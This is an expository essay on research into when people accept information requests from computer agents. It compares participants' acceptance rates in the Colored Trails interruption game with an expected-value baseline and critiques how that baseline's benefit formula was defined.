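# How people answer requests from AI systems, compared with what expected value recommends

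## What it means to answer a request rationally

Computer programs that work alongside people sometimes interrupt them to ask for information, help with a task, or permission to go ahead. The person can answer or keep working, and either choice may turn out to be wrong. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to calculate the better choice. In experiments, people's choices often differ from the calculated one.

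*Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities for Effective Teamwork* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) describes a writing assistant that searches for bibliographical information while its user writes an academic paper. When it finds something that fits the user's keywords, it may interrupt to ask whether to cite it. Asking about every such paper would disrupt the writing, but never asking could leave the program searching in the wrong direction. The user therefore has to decide, while writing, which questions are worth answering.

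A *request* is a message from a machine that a person may accept or refuse. Responding somewhat sets back the person's own task. Whether to accept depends on things that nobody knows for certain when the request arrives. The standard way to handle this uncertainty is to calculate *expected value* by multiplying the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products.

Suppose an assistant has found two groups of papers and does not know which one the writer needs. Without an answer, it picks the right group half of the time, and a wrong pick takes twelve minutes to repair. An answer therefore saves 0.5 × 12 = 6 minutes on average. Answering and then getting back into the paragraph takes the writer two minutes, so the writer should answer. If the assistant instead picked correctly nine times in ten without help, the question on the screen would look the same, but an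 answer would save only 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 minutes on average. That is less than the two minutes it takes to answer, so the writer should keep writing.

In general form, with P for the person and A for the assistant, the joint benefit of accepting is

B = B_P + B_A,

where each part is the expected payoff if the person accepts minus the expected payoff if the person refuses. The cost of stopping is already inside these differences: in the example B_P is −2, B_A is +6 and B is +4. The rule is to accept when B is positive and to refuse when it is negative. At zero nothing hangs on the answer. Kamar and Grosz (2007), in *Applying MDP Approaches for Estimating Outcome of Interaction in Collaborative Human-Computer Settings*, set out the calculation in this way for a person and a program that work as a team.

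A program's gain counts as a gain to the shared work. A better search, for example, gives the writer a better paper. In Kamar and colleagues' experiments, participants played a game with a joint score and earned money in proportion to their total performance, so a point the program won was worth as much to them as a point of their own.

### Where the question came from

The calculation grew out of research on when a computer should interrupt its user. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), which dates from 1999, weighs the costs and benefits of email alerts. The software estimates what the user is attending to from the calendar, the sounds in the office, and keyboard and mouse activity. An alert has a different cost in each state of attention, and the expected cost of alerting is the average of these costs, weighted by the probability of each state. The benefit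 is the value of learning about a message now instead of when the user would have checked the inbox anyway. The system should send the alert when that value exceeds the expected cost. Both the cost and the value are the user's. The program only delivers messages, and the formula has no term for anything the program might need. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz addressed the wider design problem of how to combine automated services with direct control by the user, using a scheduling program called LookOut as his example.

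Work on adjustable autonomy examined how a system should choose when to hand a decision over to a person. The systems were agents, programs that act on someone's behalf. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, first published in 2002, built such agents for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software proxy named Friday that could reschedule meetings or order lunch. Friday often lacked facts its user had, such as whether the user would reach a meeting on time, but it could not keep asking. One of its possible strategies was to try to decide alone, then announce a delay to the other participants to gain time, and only then ask the user.

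In *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities for Effective Human-Computer Teamwork* (2013), Kamar, Gal and Grosz criticize this earlier work for considering the benefit to the computer system or to the user, "but not both". Their 2009 article more accurately acknowledged that a few models had combined the two. Scerri and colleagues state that interrupting a user has high costs, and their agents weigh those costs against the quality of the decision. Their model mostly leaves out the user's own judgement of the request. The user in it may reply late, badly or not at all, but does not weigh up the request and decline it. Once users have that choice, experiments are needed to find out how they make it.

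The same problem has returned with assistants built on large language models, which can now operate a person's calendar and email. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that organises a busy week. It may be able to move a routine appointment without approval but need approval to cancel an important meeting, and it would lose its usefulness if it asked for confirmation of everything. The paper refers readers back to the adjustable-autonomy literature for methods. It also notes that passing a decision to a person achieves nothing if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it, a limit that a simple sum of gains and losses can hide.

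### Acceptance rates and the price of a deviation

The *rational baseline* is the answer that maximises expected payoff under the rules of an experiment. Kamar and Grosz calculate it for a hypothetical person who is fully rational and has unlimited computing power. Models of this kind supply a standard of comparison, and Kamar and colleagues say they did not intend theirs to predict how people respond.

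Under the baseline, a person accepts 100% of requests with a positive benefit and 0% of those with a negative benefit. People's actual *acceptance rate*, the share of requests of a given kind that they accept, falls in between. A *deviation* is the difference between this rate and the baseline rate. People deviate by refusing beneficial requests or accepting harmful ones.

The words "of a given kind" matter in that definition because two people can have the same overall acceptance rate and make very different numbers of errors. Given sixty beneficial and forty harmful requests, someone who answers all of them correctly accepts 60%. Someone who accepts 60% at random, regardless of content, will make 48 errors on average, refusing 24 of the beneficial requests and accepting 24 of the harmful ones. The difference shows only when acceptance rates are calculated separately for each level of benefit.

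When a request goes unanswered, a computer log may not show whether the person decided not to respond or never noticed it. The survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) uses "attentiveness" for the attention a user pays to a new interruption, and "receptivity" for the user's decision about how to respond after taking in clues such as the sender and the urgency. The expected-value baseline applies only to that decision, and a person who never noticed the request has not refused it.

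Even a properly calculated rate of wrong answers doesn't measure how much benefit people lose. The average loss per request is that rate multiplied by the benefit at stake. In the interruption game, a board game in which a program asks a person for information that it lacks, Kamar and colleagues found that people who believed they were playing with a computer accepted 27% of requests that came early in the game and had a joint benefit of 1.0. They accepted 79% of requests that came late and had a benefit of 3.5. Refusing 73% of the early requests lost an average of 0.73 × 1.0 = 0.73 per request, and refusing 21% of the late ones lost 0.21 × 3.5 = 0.735. The average loss was nearly the same, although people refused the early requests more than three times as often.

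### Noise, other aims and mistaken beliefs

People can depart from the baseline because they choose imprecisely, because they want something other than the joint payoff, or because they have the facts wrong. These causes produce different patterns in the data, but the patterns overlap, which makes the causes harder to tell apart.

Imprecise choice, or noise, covers slips, haste and the plain difficulty of the calculation. The usual description is *logit choice*, in which the probability of accepting rises smoothly with the benefit:

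P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λB)).

λ, which is never negative, measures how sensitive the person is to the benefit. At λ = 0, the person is equally likely to accept or refuse any request. As λ grows, the curve steepens, and in the limit it becomes the yes-or-no step of the rational baseline. When B is zero, the probability is one half for every λ. The figures below use the formula with λ = 1. Apart from zero, the benefits are those that Kamar and colleagues used in their game.

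| Joint benefit B | Rational baseline | Acceptance under logit choice | Average loss per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | refuse | 18% | 0.27 |
| 0 | either | 50% | 0 |
| 1.0 | accept | 73% | 0.27 |
| 3.5 | accept | 97% | 0.10 |
| 6.0 | accept | 99.8% | 0.01 |

If noise were the only source of error, errors would be most frequent for requests worth close to zero and would become rare as the stakes grew. A gain and a loss of the same size would produce the same share of errors. The average loss would be largest for requests of moderate size (where λ times the size of the benefit is about 1.3), because errors about tiny benefits lose little and people seldom get large ones wrong. The same person would also answer the same request differently on different occasions. Noise of this sort cannot push acceptance of a beneficial request below one half. No value of λ yields the 27% acceptance rate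 that people showed for an early request worth 1.0, so something besides noise must have affected those answers.

People may depart from the baseline because they have other aims. A person may turn down a profitable offer because the division seems unfair, or may care more about his or her own task. In the second case, the person accepts when B_P + wB_A is positive, where w is the weight on the assistant's benefit and w = 1 gives the baseline. In the writing example the sum is −2 + 6w, so a writer with w below one third refuses a request that would have saved the pair four minutes. Such aims can lead to different acceptance rates for two requests that have the same joint benefit but divide it differently between person and assistant. Kamar and colleagues tested for this by measuring whether the person's benefit and the program's benefit each affected the answers, although only the sum counted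 towards the score. More generally, an experimenter can vary something that makes no difference to the baseline, and if acceptance changes, people are responding to more than the joint payoff.

A deviation of this kind may not be a mistake. Someone who values fairness and refuses an unfair offer may still be maximising expected value, given what they care about. Here, "deviation" means only that the refusal departs from what the experimenter's payoffs recommend.

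People with mistaken beliefs apply the expected value rule correctly, but to wrong estimates. A writer who thinks the assistant is right nine times in ten, when it is guessing, will refuse a question that was worth answering. Earlier studies of interruption, which Kamar and colleagues review, suggest that people often make such errors, underestimating their own benefit from an interruption and assuming that the interrupter benefits more. If mistaken beliefs explain why people depart from the baseline, their own estimates of the benefit should predict their answers better than the true benefit does, and telling them the true benefit should bring their answers back towards the baseline. Telling it to someone who simply cares less about the program's task should change very little.

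The answers alone often do not show which explanation is correct. In some games the experimenters told participants that their partner was another person, although it was always a program. If people accept more readily when told this, they may believe that a person will make better use of the information, or they may be less willing to inconvenience themselves for a machine. Replacing B with B − θ in the logit formula, where θ is the benefit at which a person accepts half of the time, can measure the reluctance but cannot identify its cause.

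All of these readings depend on the baseline having the right payoffs. The rules of a game set the payoffs, but in an office nobody knows precisely how much a distraction disrupts someone's work, and a refusal that looks like a deviation may be a sound response to a harm that the researcher left out. This is a good reason to begin with a game, even if it is far from real writing.

### From judging answers to predicting them

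Kamar and Grosz planned to use the baseline in two stages. They would first compare people's answers with the rational value of each request to find biases, then use those biases to design systems that could predict more accurately whether a person would accept. The later articles carried out both stages. Researchers judge people's answers against the rational model in the first stage, but in the second they judge predictions against what people actually did, and the rational rule becomes one forecaster among several. In the interruption game, predicting that people accept whenever the joint benefit is positive matched 82% of the recorded answers, and the best model that Kamar and colleagues trained on those answers reached 88%.

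A program can use forecasts of whether a person will accept a request to decide whether to send it. Outside the game, even a refused request takes a moment of the person's attention. If that attention is worth c, the benefit of accepting is B, and the probability of acceptance is p, the program should ask only when pB is greater than c. It needs to estimate p for real people, but not for a fully rational person, who accepts whenever B is positive. For example, if a request has a benefit of 1.0 and reading it takes attention worth 0.5, the program should send it only if the chance of acceptance is above one half. At an acceptance rate of 27%, it should not send the request, even though the person would benefit from accepting.

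Noise also limits how accurate the forecasts can become. If people accept a certain kind of request 73% of the time, and nothing observable distinguishes the times they accept from the times they refuse, the best possible forecast is "accept", and it will be wrong 27% of the time. A predictor's score therefore has to be compared with how consistently people answer, and 100% may be impossible for any program. A high score also does not mean that people's answers were good, since a model can score well by accurately predicting answers that reflect a prejudice against requests from computers.

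## The interruption game and its rational answer

The interruption game has two players, a *principal* and an *agent*. The agent needs information that the principal has, and may ask for it. The principal decides whether to stop and give it. In the experiments, people played the principal and a program played the agent. Kamar and Grosz built the first version in 2007 on Colored Trails, a software platform for studying decisions in board games. The later experiments changed some of the game's rules.

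### The rules

The board is six squares by six, and a game in the experiment lasted ten rounds. Each player has its own position and its own goal square, and can move one square per round. A player who lands on its goal earns 10 points, and the goal then jumps to a random place. Two squares picked at random on such a board lie just under four steps apart on average, so ten rounds leave time for perhaps two or three goals, and a single lost round can cost one of them. Both players' points go into one total. (In the 2007 version a goal was worth less the longer a player took to reach it. The flat 10 points came later.)

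After each round, a goal may also drift to another square, more likely a near one than a far one, but never one closer to its player. The 2009 article centres this drift on the player's position, but the 2013 article and the 2007 paper, which prints the algorithm, centre it on the goal's own position, so the 2009 wording is probably a mistake.

The principal sees the whole board, with both players and both goals. The agent sees its own goal only at the start. After that, it has to estimate the goal's position from where the goal was and how goals tend to drift, so its estimate gets vaguer every round. The principal can also see this estimate as shading on the board, with darker squares where the agent thinks the goal is more likely to be.

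The agent may ask the principal where its goal is. If the principal accepts, the game reveals the goal's current square, and neither player moves in that round. The agent gets no further updates, so the information immediately starts to become outdated. If the principal refuses, both players carry on without penalty. Kamar and colleagues point out that an agent with unlimited requests could therefore keep asking until the principal accepted. In the experiment, they limited the agent to one request per game so that regret over an earlier answer would not affect a later one. The limit also makes the mathematics much easier.

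### What the principal can expect to score

Without the request, the principal's task of chasing a drifting goal is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of one decision-maker in a world that changes partly by chance. An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. A *policy* assigns an action to every state and round, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

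For the principal, a state is its own square p, its goal's square g and the round h. The value of a state is the number of points the principal can expect from there to the end of the game if it plays as well as possible:

V_P(p, g, h) = max over moves of [reward now + Σ probability of next state × V_P(next state)].

The formula defines the value of each round using the rounds after it, so the calculation starts with the last round. With one round left, a goal on the next square is worth 10 and any other goal is worth 0. With two rounds left and the goal two squares away, a principal who walks straight towards it can expect 10 times the probability that the goal is one step away after the first move.

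A program can do this by building a tree that branches over the player's four possible moves and then over the 36 squares where the goal might end up. The tree has (4 × 36)^10, or about 4 × 10^21, branches over ten rounds. But most branches lead to states the program has already evaluated, so if it stores their values, it needs to visit at most 36² × 10 = 12,960 states.

### What the agent can expect to score

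The agent's task is the same except that it cannot see what it is chasing. Kamar and colleagues model it in 2009 as an MDP without observations. In place of the goal's position, the state contains the agent's *belief* b, a probability for each of the 36 squares. After each round the agent updates the belief using the rule by which goals drift:

b′(c′) = Σ_c b(c) × P(goal moves from c to c′).

The new probability that the goal is on a square is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it could have got there. The agent's expected reward for standing on a square is 10 times its belief that the goal is on that square. V_A(l, b, h) is the total reward the agent can expect from square l with belief b in round h.

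There are infinitely many possible beliefs, but the agent can reach only a few. It starts from a known location and the update is deterministic, so the last sighting and the agent's moves since then completely determine the belief. In the 2007 version, an agent that steps on a square and scores nothing also rules that square out before it updates.

Even so, the search grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Kamar and Grosz tried a shortcut in which the agent considers only moves that bring it closer to its goal. In a game with moderate uncertainty, the shortcut picked a different move from the full calculation in 3% of states. In those states, the best move was a step away from the goal. A goal is not allowed to move closer to its player, so when the agent steps away, its goal has fewer squares to move to.

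### When the agent should ask

The agent now needs to compare two futures, one with an interruption and one without. For the principal, an interruption means standing still for a round while its goal drifts:

EBI_P = Σ P(goal moves from g to g′) × V_P(p, g′, h+1) − V_P(p, g, h).

For the agent, it means losing the same round but learning where the goal is. It does not know in advance what it will learn, so it averages over the possible answers, weighted by its belief:

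EBI_A = Σ b(g) × V_A(l, b_g, h+1) − V_A(l, b, h).

Here b_g is an agent's belief one round of drift after learning that the goal was on square g. The *expected benefit of interruption* is EBI = EBI_P + EBI_A, and the agent asks only if EBI is positive. The principal's part is negative, since the principal gives up a move and learns nothing new. The agent's part can be positive or negative. An agent that is already nearly certain of its goal gives up a round and gains very little in return.

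Suppose, as a simplified case, that the goals don't move, three rounds remain, and the agent has time to reach only one goal, worth 10 points. The agent believes its goal is two steps to the left with probability 0.6 and two steps to the right with probability 0.4. Without help it should go left, for an expected score of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. It cannot try both sides, because after two steps to the left it would be four steps from the other square with one round remaining. With help it stands still for one round, then walks two steps to the correct square and scores 10, so its expected gain is 4 points. If the pause lowers the principal's expected score by 3 points, then EBI = 4 − 3 = +1, and the agent should ask.

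### Why nobody solves the whole game at once

The calculation so far adds separate values for the two tasks. Finding the best strategy for the pair would require considering both players together, including what each knows and how each will respond to the other. The usual model for this is the *decentralised* Markov decision process (Dec-MDP), in which several players each act on their own observations and the rewards depend on what they all do.

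Such problems are extremely hard in general. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman 2013, originally from 2000) proves this with a tiling puzzle. Two players are each shown a randomly chosen square of an enormous floor. Without talking or knowing which square the other has seen, each names a tile for their own square. The pair loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same correctly matched floor. They can be sure of never losing only if they have agreed beforehand on a correctly matched tile for every square. Finding a perfect strategy is therefore as hard as tiling the whole floor, which has exponentially more squares than the puzzle's description has symbols.

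No algorithm can therefore solve all such problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. In the worst case the time needed is probably doubly exponential, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. For example, a player who makes one of two possible observations before each of ten moves must prepare for 2,046 possible histories of observations. With four actions to choose from after each history, that player has 4^2,046 policies, a number with more than 1,200 digits, and a planner has to find the best pair of policies, one for each player. Planning for a single player takes only polynomial time if the player sees the state, and at worst exponential time if the player has partial information.

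It is less clear how far these results apply to a game on 36 squares. Bernstein and colleagues left open the case of two players who between them see the complete state, which applies here because the principal sees everything. For two players, Kamar and colleagues rely on a later article from 2002. A theorem about the worst case also does not prove that any particular game is hard. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes of shared problems that range from the hardest kind to those solvable in polynomial time. Dibangoye (2024), in *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, studies teams in which each member knows everything that its subordinate knows, and notes that researchers had already recognised the two-player version as tractable. The interruption game closely resembles this structure because the principal knows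 everything that the agent knows, so a specialised method might have solved the whole game.

### Splitting the game in two

Kamar and colleagues used a different feature of the game, which is that the players mostly act independently. A writer writes and a program searches, and they affect each other only when one asks the other something. The researchers call such a problem a *nearly decomposable* Markov decision process, or NED-MDP. Each player must have its own state and reward, and the joint reward must be the sum of the two individual rewards. Each action must be either individual, such as moving, which affects only the player who takes it, or joint, which both players carry out. The game has one joint action, in which the agent interrupts and the principal accepts.

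Under these conditions, the value of any joint strategy is the sum of its values to the two players. The proof works backwards from the last round, where only the rewards remain and the joint reward is by definition the sum of the two players' rewards. If the joint value is the sum of the players' values in one round, the same holds in the round before, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

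This does not yet let the players plan separately, because they have to stop in the same round. The algorithm NED-DECOP therefore fixes the stops first. It writes each plan as a sequence of types, I for a round of individual action and J for a joint one. With three rounds left there are eight sequences, from I-I-I to J-J-J. For each sequence, a *query model* computes the highest value one player can get if the players stop in exactly the J rounds. A *coordination model* does the same for the other player, adds the two values and picks the sequence with the highest total. The algorithm can ignore moves left or right in individual rounds when comparing sequences, because each move matters only to the player who makes it.

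With k joint actions and H rounds the work amounts to

(k + 1)^H × Ω + Θ,

where Ω is the cost of solving the query model once and Θ that of solving the coordination model. Ten rounds with one joint action give 2^10 = 1,024 sequences. The query model runs again for every sequence, so it should represent the easier task, which in this game is the principal's. The total is still exponential in the number of rounds, but no longer doubly exponential. In a comparison on boards of various sizes, NED-DECOP took exponentially less time than an exact algorithm that evaluates pairs of policies.

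The saving depends on assuming that both players see the same things. In the version of the game that Kamar and colleagues formalised in 2013, neither player can see the agent's goal until an accepted request reveals it. If the assumption holds, the algorithm's decisions about when to stop are optimal. Kamar and colleagues acknowledge that the real principal does see the goal, and they outline an extension in which the agent allows for this and expects some refusals.

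### One request, and nothing after it

The agent can make only one request per game. Whether the principal accepts or refuses it, the two players then work on independent tasks until the end, so the value of each outcome is exactly the sum of the two individual task values. If the agent could ask several times, this sum would not be exact, because a request in round 3 would affect the value of another in round 6.

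With ten rounds and at most one interruption, only 11 sequences are possible, one for each round in which the interruption could come and one with no interruption. The experiment used the simpler 2007 algorithm, which Kamar and colleagues say gives the same result as NED-DECOP in this case.

EBI is a more exact guide to how the principal should answer than to when the agent should ask. Its formula compares asking now with never asking, but an agent that does not ask now can still use its request later. A positive EBI therefore shows that asking now is better than never asking, but not whether asking in the next round would be better still. NED-DECOP can make that comparison. In the example, waiting gains nothing. If the agent steps left before asking, it has one move remaining after the pause, which is enough to reach a goal on the left, where it would have arrived anyway, but not one on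 the right.

### What the principal should answer

The principal can do better than the agent's estimate, because the principal sees where the goal is. Kamar and colleagues therefore judge people's answers by the *actual benefit of interruption* (ABI). In their 2009 article, with g now standing for the agent's true goal, the formula is

ABI = EBI_P + [V_A(l, b_g, h+1) − V_A(l, b, h)].

Unlike EBI, ABI does not average over possible answers, because the principal knows which answer the agent will get. ABI is the joint benefit B in the rational baseline, so its sign determines whether the principal should accept the request. If ABI is negative, the principal should refuse even when the agent asked in good faith, with a positive EBI.

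The last term, V_A(l, b, h), is the same as in EBI, however. It is the score the agent *believes* it will get without help. The principal sees both the true goal and the shading that shows the agent's belief, and so can work out where the agent will go and whether it will find anything there. Read literally, then, the formula uses the principal's knowledge for the case where the agent gets help but not for the case where it doesn't.

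The 2013 article reaches the same result in a different way. It defines ABI as the difference between two joint values, one with the interruption and one without. The equation for the value without the interruption is supposed to represent the principal's side, but it repeats the equation already given for the agent's side, including the agent's updated belief. The model also sets the reward equal to the agent's belief that it is on its goal, whether or not it is. This is consistent with the simplified game, in which nobody sees the agent's goal, but the principal in the experiment did see it.

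In the example the two ways of counting come apart:

| | Goal on the left (belief 0.6) | Goal on the right (belief 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's points with help | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent's points without help | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Cost to the principal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Joint benefit by the true location | −3 | +7 | +1 |
| ABI by the printed formula | +1 | +1 | +1 |

If the goal is on the left, the agent is already heading for it and will score 10 without help, so the interruption gains it nothing and the principal loses 3 points. If the goal is on the right, the agent is walking away from it and will score nothing without help, so helping is worth 10 − 3 = 7 points. The printed formula gives +1 in both cases because it subtracts 6, a score the agent will never get.

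The corrected formula replaces V_A(l, b, h) with the average score that an agent planning by belief b will actually obtain when its goal is at g. This raises the benefit when the agent is heading the wrong way and lowers it when the agent is heading the right way. The corrected and printed benefits both equal EBI when averaged over the possible goal locations, weighted by the agent's belief. The correction therefore leaves the agent's decision to ask unchanged and affects only how the answer is judged.

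The printed formula happens to give the same result here for either true location, but in other cases its result can change with the location in the wrong direction. Suppose that a goal on the right is harder to catch, so that even an informed agent reaches it only eight times in ten. With everything else unchanged, EBI is +0.2, so the agent still has reason to ask. The printed ABI is 10 − 6 − 3 = +1 for a goal on the left and 8 − 6 − 3 = −1 for one on the right. Calculated from the true location, the benefits are −3 and +5, respectively. A principal who followed the printed formula would accept exactly the requests they should refuse and lose an average of 1.8 points per request, while one who reversed every answer would gain an average of 2.

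### How rational the baseline is

The 2009 article calls its baseline "fully rational" and says the principal can determine ABI with certainty. If the software computed ABI as the equations state, "fully rational" is too strong. In the original example, a principal who follows the printed formula accepts every request and gains 1 point per request on average. A principal who looks at the board and accepts only when the goal is on the right gains 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 points. The second principal maximises expected payoff under the rules, as a rational baseline should, but is scored as refusing 60% of beneficial requests, while the first is scored as perfectly rational.

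The printed equations fit the 2013 article's definition of ABI as the value when no uncertainty remains about the information that the interruption provides. Taken literally, that definition means the benefit is calculated by resolving the agent's uncertainty after an accepted request but not in the alternative. The programs may also have calculated the benefit more accurately than the equations do, but the published figures do not settle whether they did. Although the largest benefit in the experiment was 6.0, well short of a whole goal, drifting goals and the principal's lost round could also keep a correctly computed benefit that low.

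At least one participant seems to have based the decision on the true location, and reported accepting when the agent was going in "the totally wrong direction". People who decide this way will agree with the printed baseline on many boards but not on others, where they may be right. The published acceptance rates are grouped by benefit, round and supposed partner, so readers cannot recount the errors board by board. Small benefits call for the most caution, because a modest correction is enough to turn a small gain into a loss.

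Any error from this problem would be in the agent's part of ABI. The principal's part is correct on either reading because it depends only on the principal's own task, which the principal can see completely. An inaccurate measure usually predicts behaviour less well, so if the agent's benefit turns out to influence people's answers less than their own benefit does, an error in the formula could explain some of the difference.

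## What people did in the interruption game

Kamar and colleagues recruited 26 people aged 19 to 46. Each person had a 20-minute tutorial and then played 25 to 35 games as the principal, earning money in proportion to the total score. The experimenters said that the partner was a computer in 540 of the 768 games and another person in the other 228, but the same program played the agent every time. A committee at Harvard University approved the deception.

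The program made its one request in round 3, 5 or 7 of the ten. The experimenters used randomly generated boards on which accepting the request had a joint benefit, measured by ABI, of −1.5, 1.0, 3.5 or 6.0 points. In their 2009 article, Kamar and colleagues describe −1.5 and 6.0 as the smallest and largest benefits possible, given that the program asked only when its own estimate of the benefit was positive. The experiment did not test how people would answer requests that would have lost the pair 5 or 10 points.

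Participants had to judge the benefit from the board. They accepted the following shares of requests:

| Partner described as | Joint benefit (ABI) | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | −1.5 | 16% | 16% | 41% |
| Computer | 1.0 | 27% | 70% | 81% |
| Computer | 3.5 | 91% | 97% | 79% |
| Computer | 6.0 | 91% | 95% | 95% |
| Person | −1.5 | 0% | 11% | 44% |
| Person | 1.0 | 72% | 94% | 100% |
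| Person | 3.5 | 91% | 94% | 88% |
| Person | 6.0 | 100% | 88% | 100% |

The baseline is 0% in the two rows for −1.5 and 100% in all the others. The articles do not give the number of games behind each rate. If the games were spread evenly, each rate for a "computer" would come from 45 games and each rate for a "person" from 19. In that case, 82% of all answers would have agreed with the baseline, which is the figure Kamar and colleagues report. The games were therefore probably spread almost evenly, and averages that count each rate equally should be close to the true averages.

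### Larger gains, better answers

The joint benefit affected people's decisions more than anything else the experimenters varied. When people thought they were playing with a computer, they accepted on average 24% of requests with a benefit of −1.5, 59% at 1.0, 89% at 3.5 and 94% at 6.0. When they thought they were playing with a person, the averages were 18%, 89%, 91% and 96%. Kamar and colleagues found that the rises from −1.5 to 1.0 and from 1.0 to 3.5 were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large, but the rise from 3.5 to 6.0 was not. They conclude that people reliably recognise a benefit once it passes a threshold of 3.5.

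The threshold may well be lower, because no request had a benefit between 1.0 and 3.5. It also seems to depend on the partner. People who thought a person was asking accepted 94% of the requests worth 1.0 in round 5 and all of those in round 7, so they could recognise a benefit of that size once the game was under way.

Kamar and colleagues also say that people clearly rejected small losses but responded less uniformly to small gains. The design gives this asymmetry only weak support, because the loss was 1.5 points and the gain was 1.0, and people should find the larger amount easier to judge whether it is a loss or a gain. A fair test would compare a loss of 1.0 with a gain of 1.0. The description also fits the early rounds much better than the late ones, since people accepted more than two in five of the harmful requests in round 7.

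In her thesis, *Reasoning Effectively Under Uncertainty for Human-Computer Teamwork*, Kamar concludes that the computed values are "a good indicator of human behavior" and adds that machine learning can help to explain how people perceive them. The values match average acceptance rates well, which rise with every step in benefit whether people thought they were helping a computer or a person. They match behavior in single situations less well. The baseline recommends the same answer to a request worth 1.0 in round 3 and in round 7, but people who thought they were playing with a computer accepted 27% of these requests in round 3 and 81% in round 7.

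### When a person seemed to be asking

Whether people believed their partner was a person or a computer mattered mainly when the gain was small. At a benefit of 1.0, people accepted 27% of round 3 requests from a "computer" and 72% from a "person". That gap of 45 percentage points narrowed to 24 in round 5 and 19 in round 7. Kamar and colleagues found the effect significant for these small gains but not for losses or larger gains. In their view, people favour other people when the value of a request is unclear, but don't care who is asking when it is clear. They connect this with research by Rilling and colleagues in which people found it harder to establish cooperation with computers than with one another.

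When the gains were larger, people accepted around nine in ten requests from a "computer", so there was little room for them to accept more from a "person". The losses are more informative, because if people were simply more obliging towards other people, they should have accepted more harmful requests from them too. Instead, in round 3 they accepted 16% of the harmful requests from a "computer" and none from a "person".

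Together, the early rates suggest that people were better at telling helpful requests from harmful ones when they thought a person was asking. Between a loss of 1.5 and a gain of 1.0, acceptance rose by 72 percentage points for a "person" and by only 11 for a "computer". People may have studied the board more carefully before refusing another person. But the evidence is thin, because the acceptance rate of zero probably comes from about 19 games. If people really accepted one harmful request in ten, 19 games would still contain no acceptances about one time in seven.

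It also matters who heard which description. According to the method descriptions in both articles, the experimenters described the partner as a person in some of the games, which suggests that the same participants played with both kinds of partner. According to the introduction to the 2013 article, though, they said this to some of the participants. If only some participants heard it, about eight of them would have played the 228 games, and eight unusually helpful people could produce much of the gap. Neither article gives the order of the games, which matters if everyone played under both descriptions, because people who played with the "person" later would also have had more practice.

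The articles also don't report whether participants believed what they were told. The program played the same way under both descriptions, so someone who had already played several games with a "computer" might have recognised its style. Participants who didn't believe they were playing with a person would presumably have treated the "person" like a computer. That would have made the measured gap smaller than the real one, so disbelief is not a reason to dismiss the effect.

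### Why late requests did better

Kamar and colleagues expected answers to move towards the baseline as the game went on, because a decision is easier to work out with fewer rounds left. This happened for requests worth 1.0, where acceptance rose from 27% to 81% for a "computer" and from 72% to 100% for a "person". But acceptance of harmful requests also rose, from 16% to 41% for a "computer" and from 0% to 44% for a "person". People became more willing to accept requests with small benefits or small losses, which moved some of their answers towards the baseline and others away from it.

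Kamar and colleagues propose that acceptance rose over the rounds because the principal loses less by accepting later in the game. In round 3 the principal has eight rounds left, and standing still for one of them can mean missing a second or third goal. In round 7, with four rounds left, a principal whose goal is two steps away can usually stop for a round and still reach it, and would have had little chance of reaching another goal anyway. When the researchers plotted the principal's loss from accepting by round, it fell as acceptance rose.

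A fully rational principal would ignore this. If two requests have the same joint benefit, a lower cost to the principal comes with a smaller gain to the agent, and the score counts only the sum. People who give the agent's gain a weight w below 1, however, will respond to the difference. Write C for the principal's cost, so that B_P = −C. The weighted benefit is then

B_P + wB_A = wB − (1 − w)C.

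When w is 1, the last term disappears and only the joint benefit B counts. When w is below 1, a lower C makes every request more attractive, whether beneficial or harmful.

For example, if w = 0.6, a request with a joint benefit of 1.0 that costs the principal 3 points has a weighted value of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the principal refuses it. If it costs the principal only 1 point, the weighted value is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the principal accepts. For a request with a joint benefit of −1.5, the same drop in cost raises the weighted value from −2.1 to −1.3. That is still negative, but someone who chooses imprecisely will accept more often when the value is closer to zero. No weight between 0 and 1 gives a harmful request a positive weighted value, and people did accept harmful requests less than half the time (41% and 44%).

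People also cared at least somewhat about the agent. They accepted most requests, even though accepting never helped the principal's own task. Someone who cared only about that task would have refused every request.

For direct evidence, Kamar and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no answer changes with some other quantity. The benefit to the principal predicted acceptance better than the benefit to the agent did. They summarize this by saying that people overestimate the importance of their own benefit. In the introduction to the 2013 article, they write more loosely that people overestimate the benefit itself. That cannot explain the refusals, because the principal's benefit is a loss in every case, and someone who overestimated it would accept too often. The researchers also suggested in 2009 that people prefer requests with a low benefit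 to the principal, but in 2013 they suggested that people prefer those with a high benefit, which fits the data.

The regression is weaker evidence than it looks. Among requests with the same joint benefit, the principal's part and the agent's part add up to the same number, so each determines the other and they predict acceptance equally well. One can predict better than the other only when the analysis combines requests with different joint benefits, so the result depends partly on which benefits the experimenters included and how the two parts happened to vary among them. Judging by the printed formula for ABI, the experimenters may also have measured the agent's part imprecisely, which would favour the principal's part.

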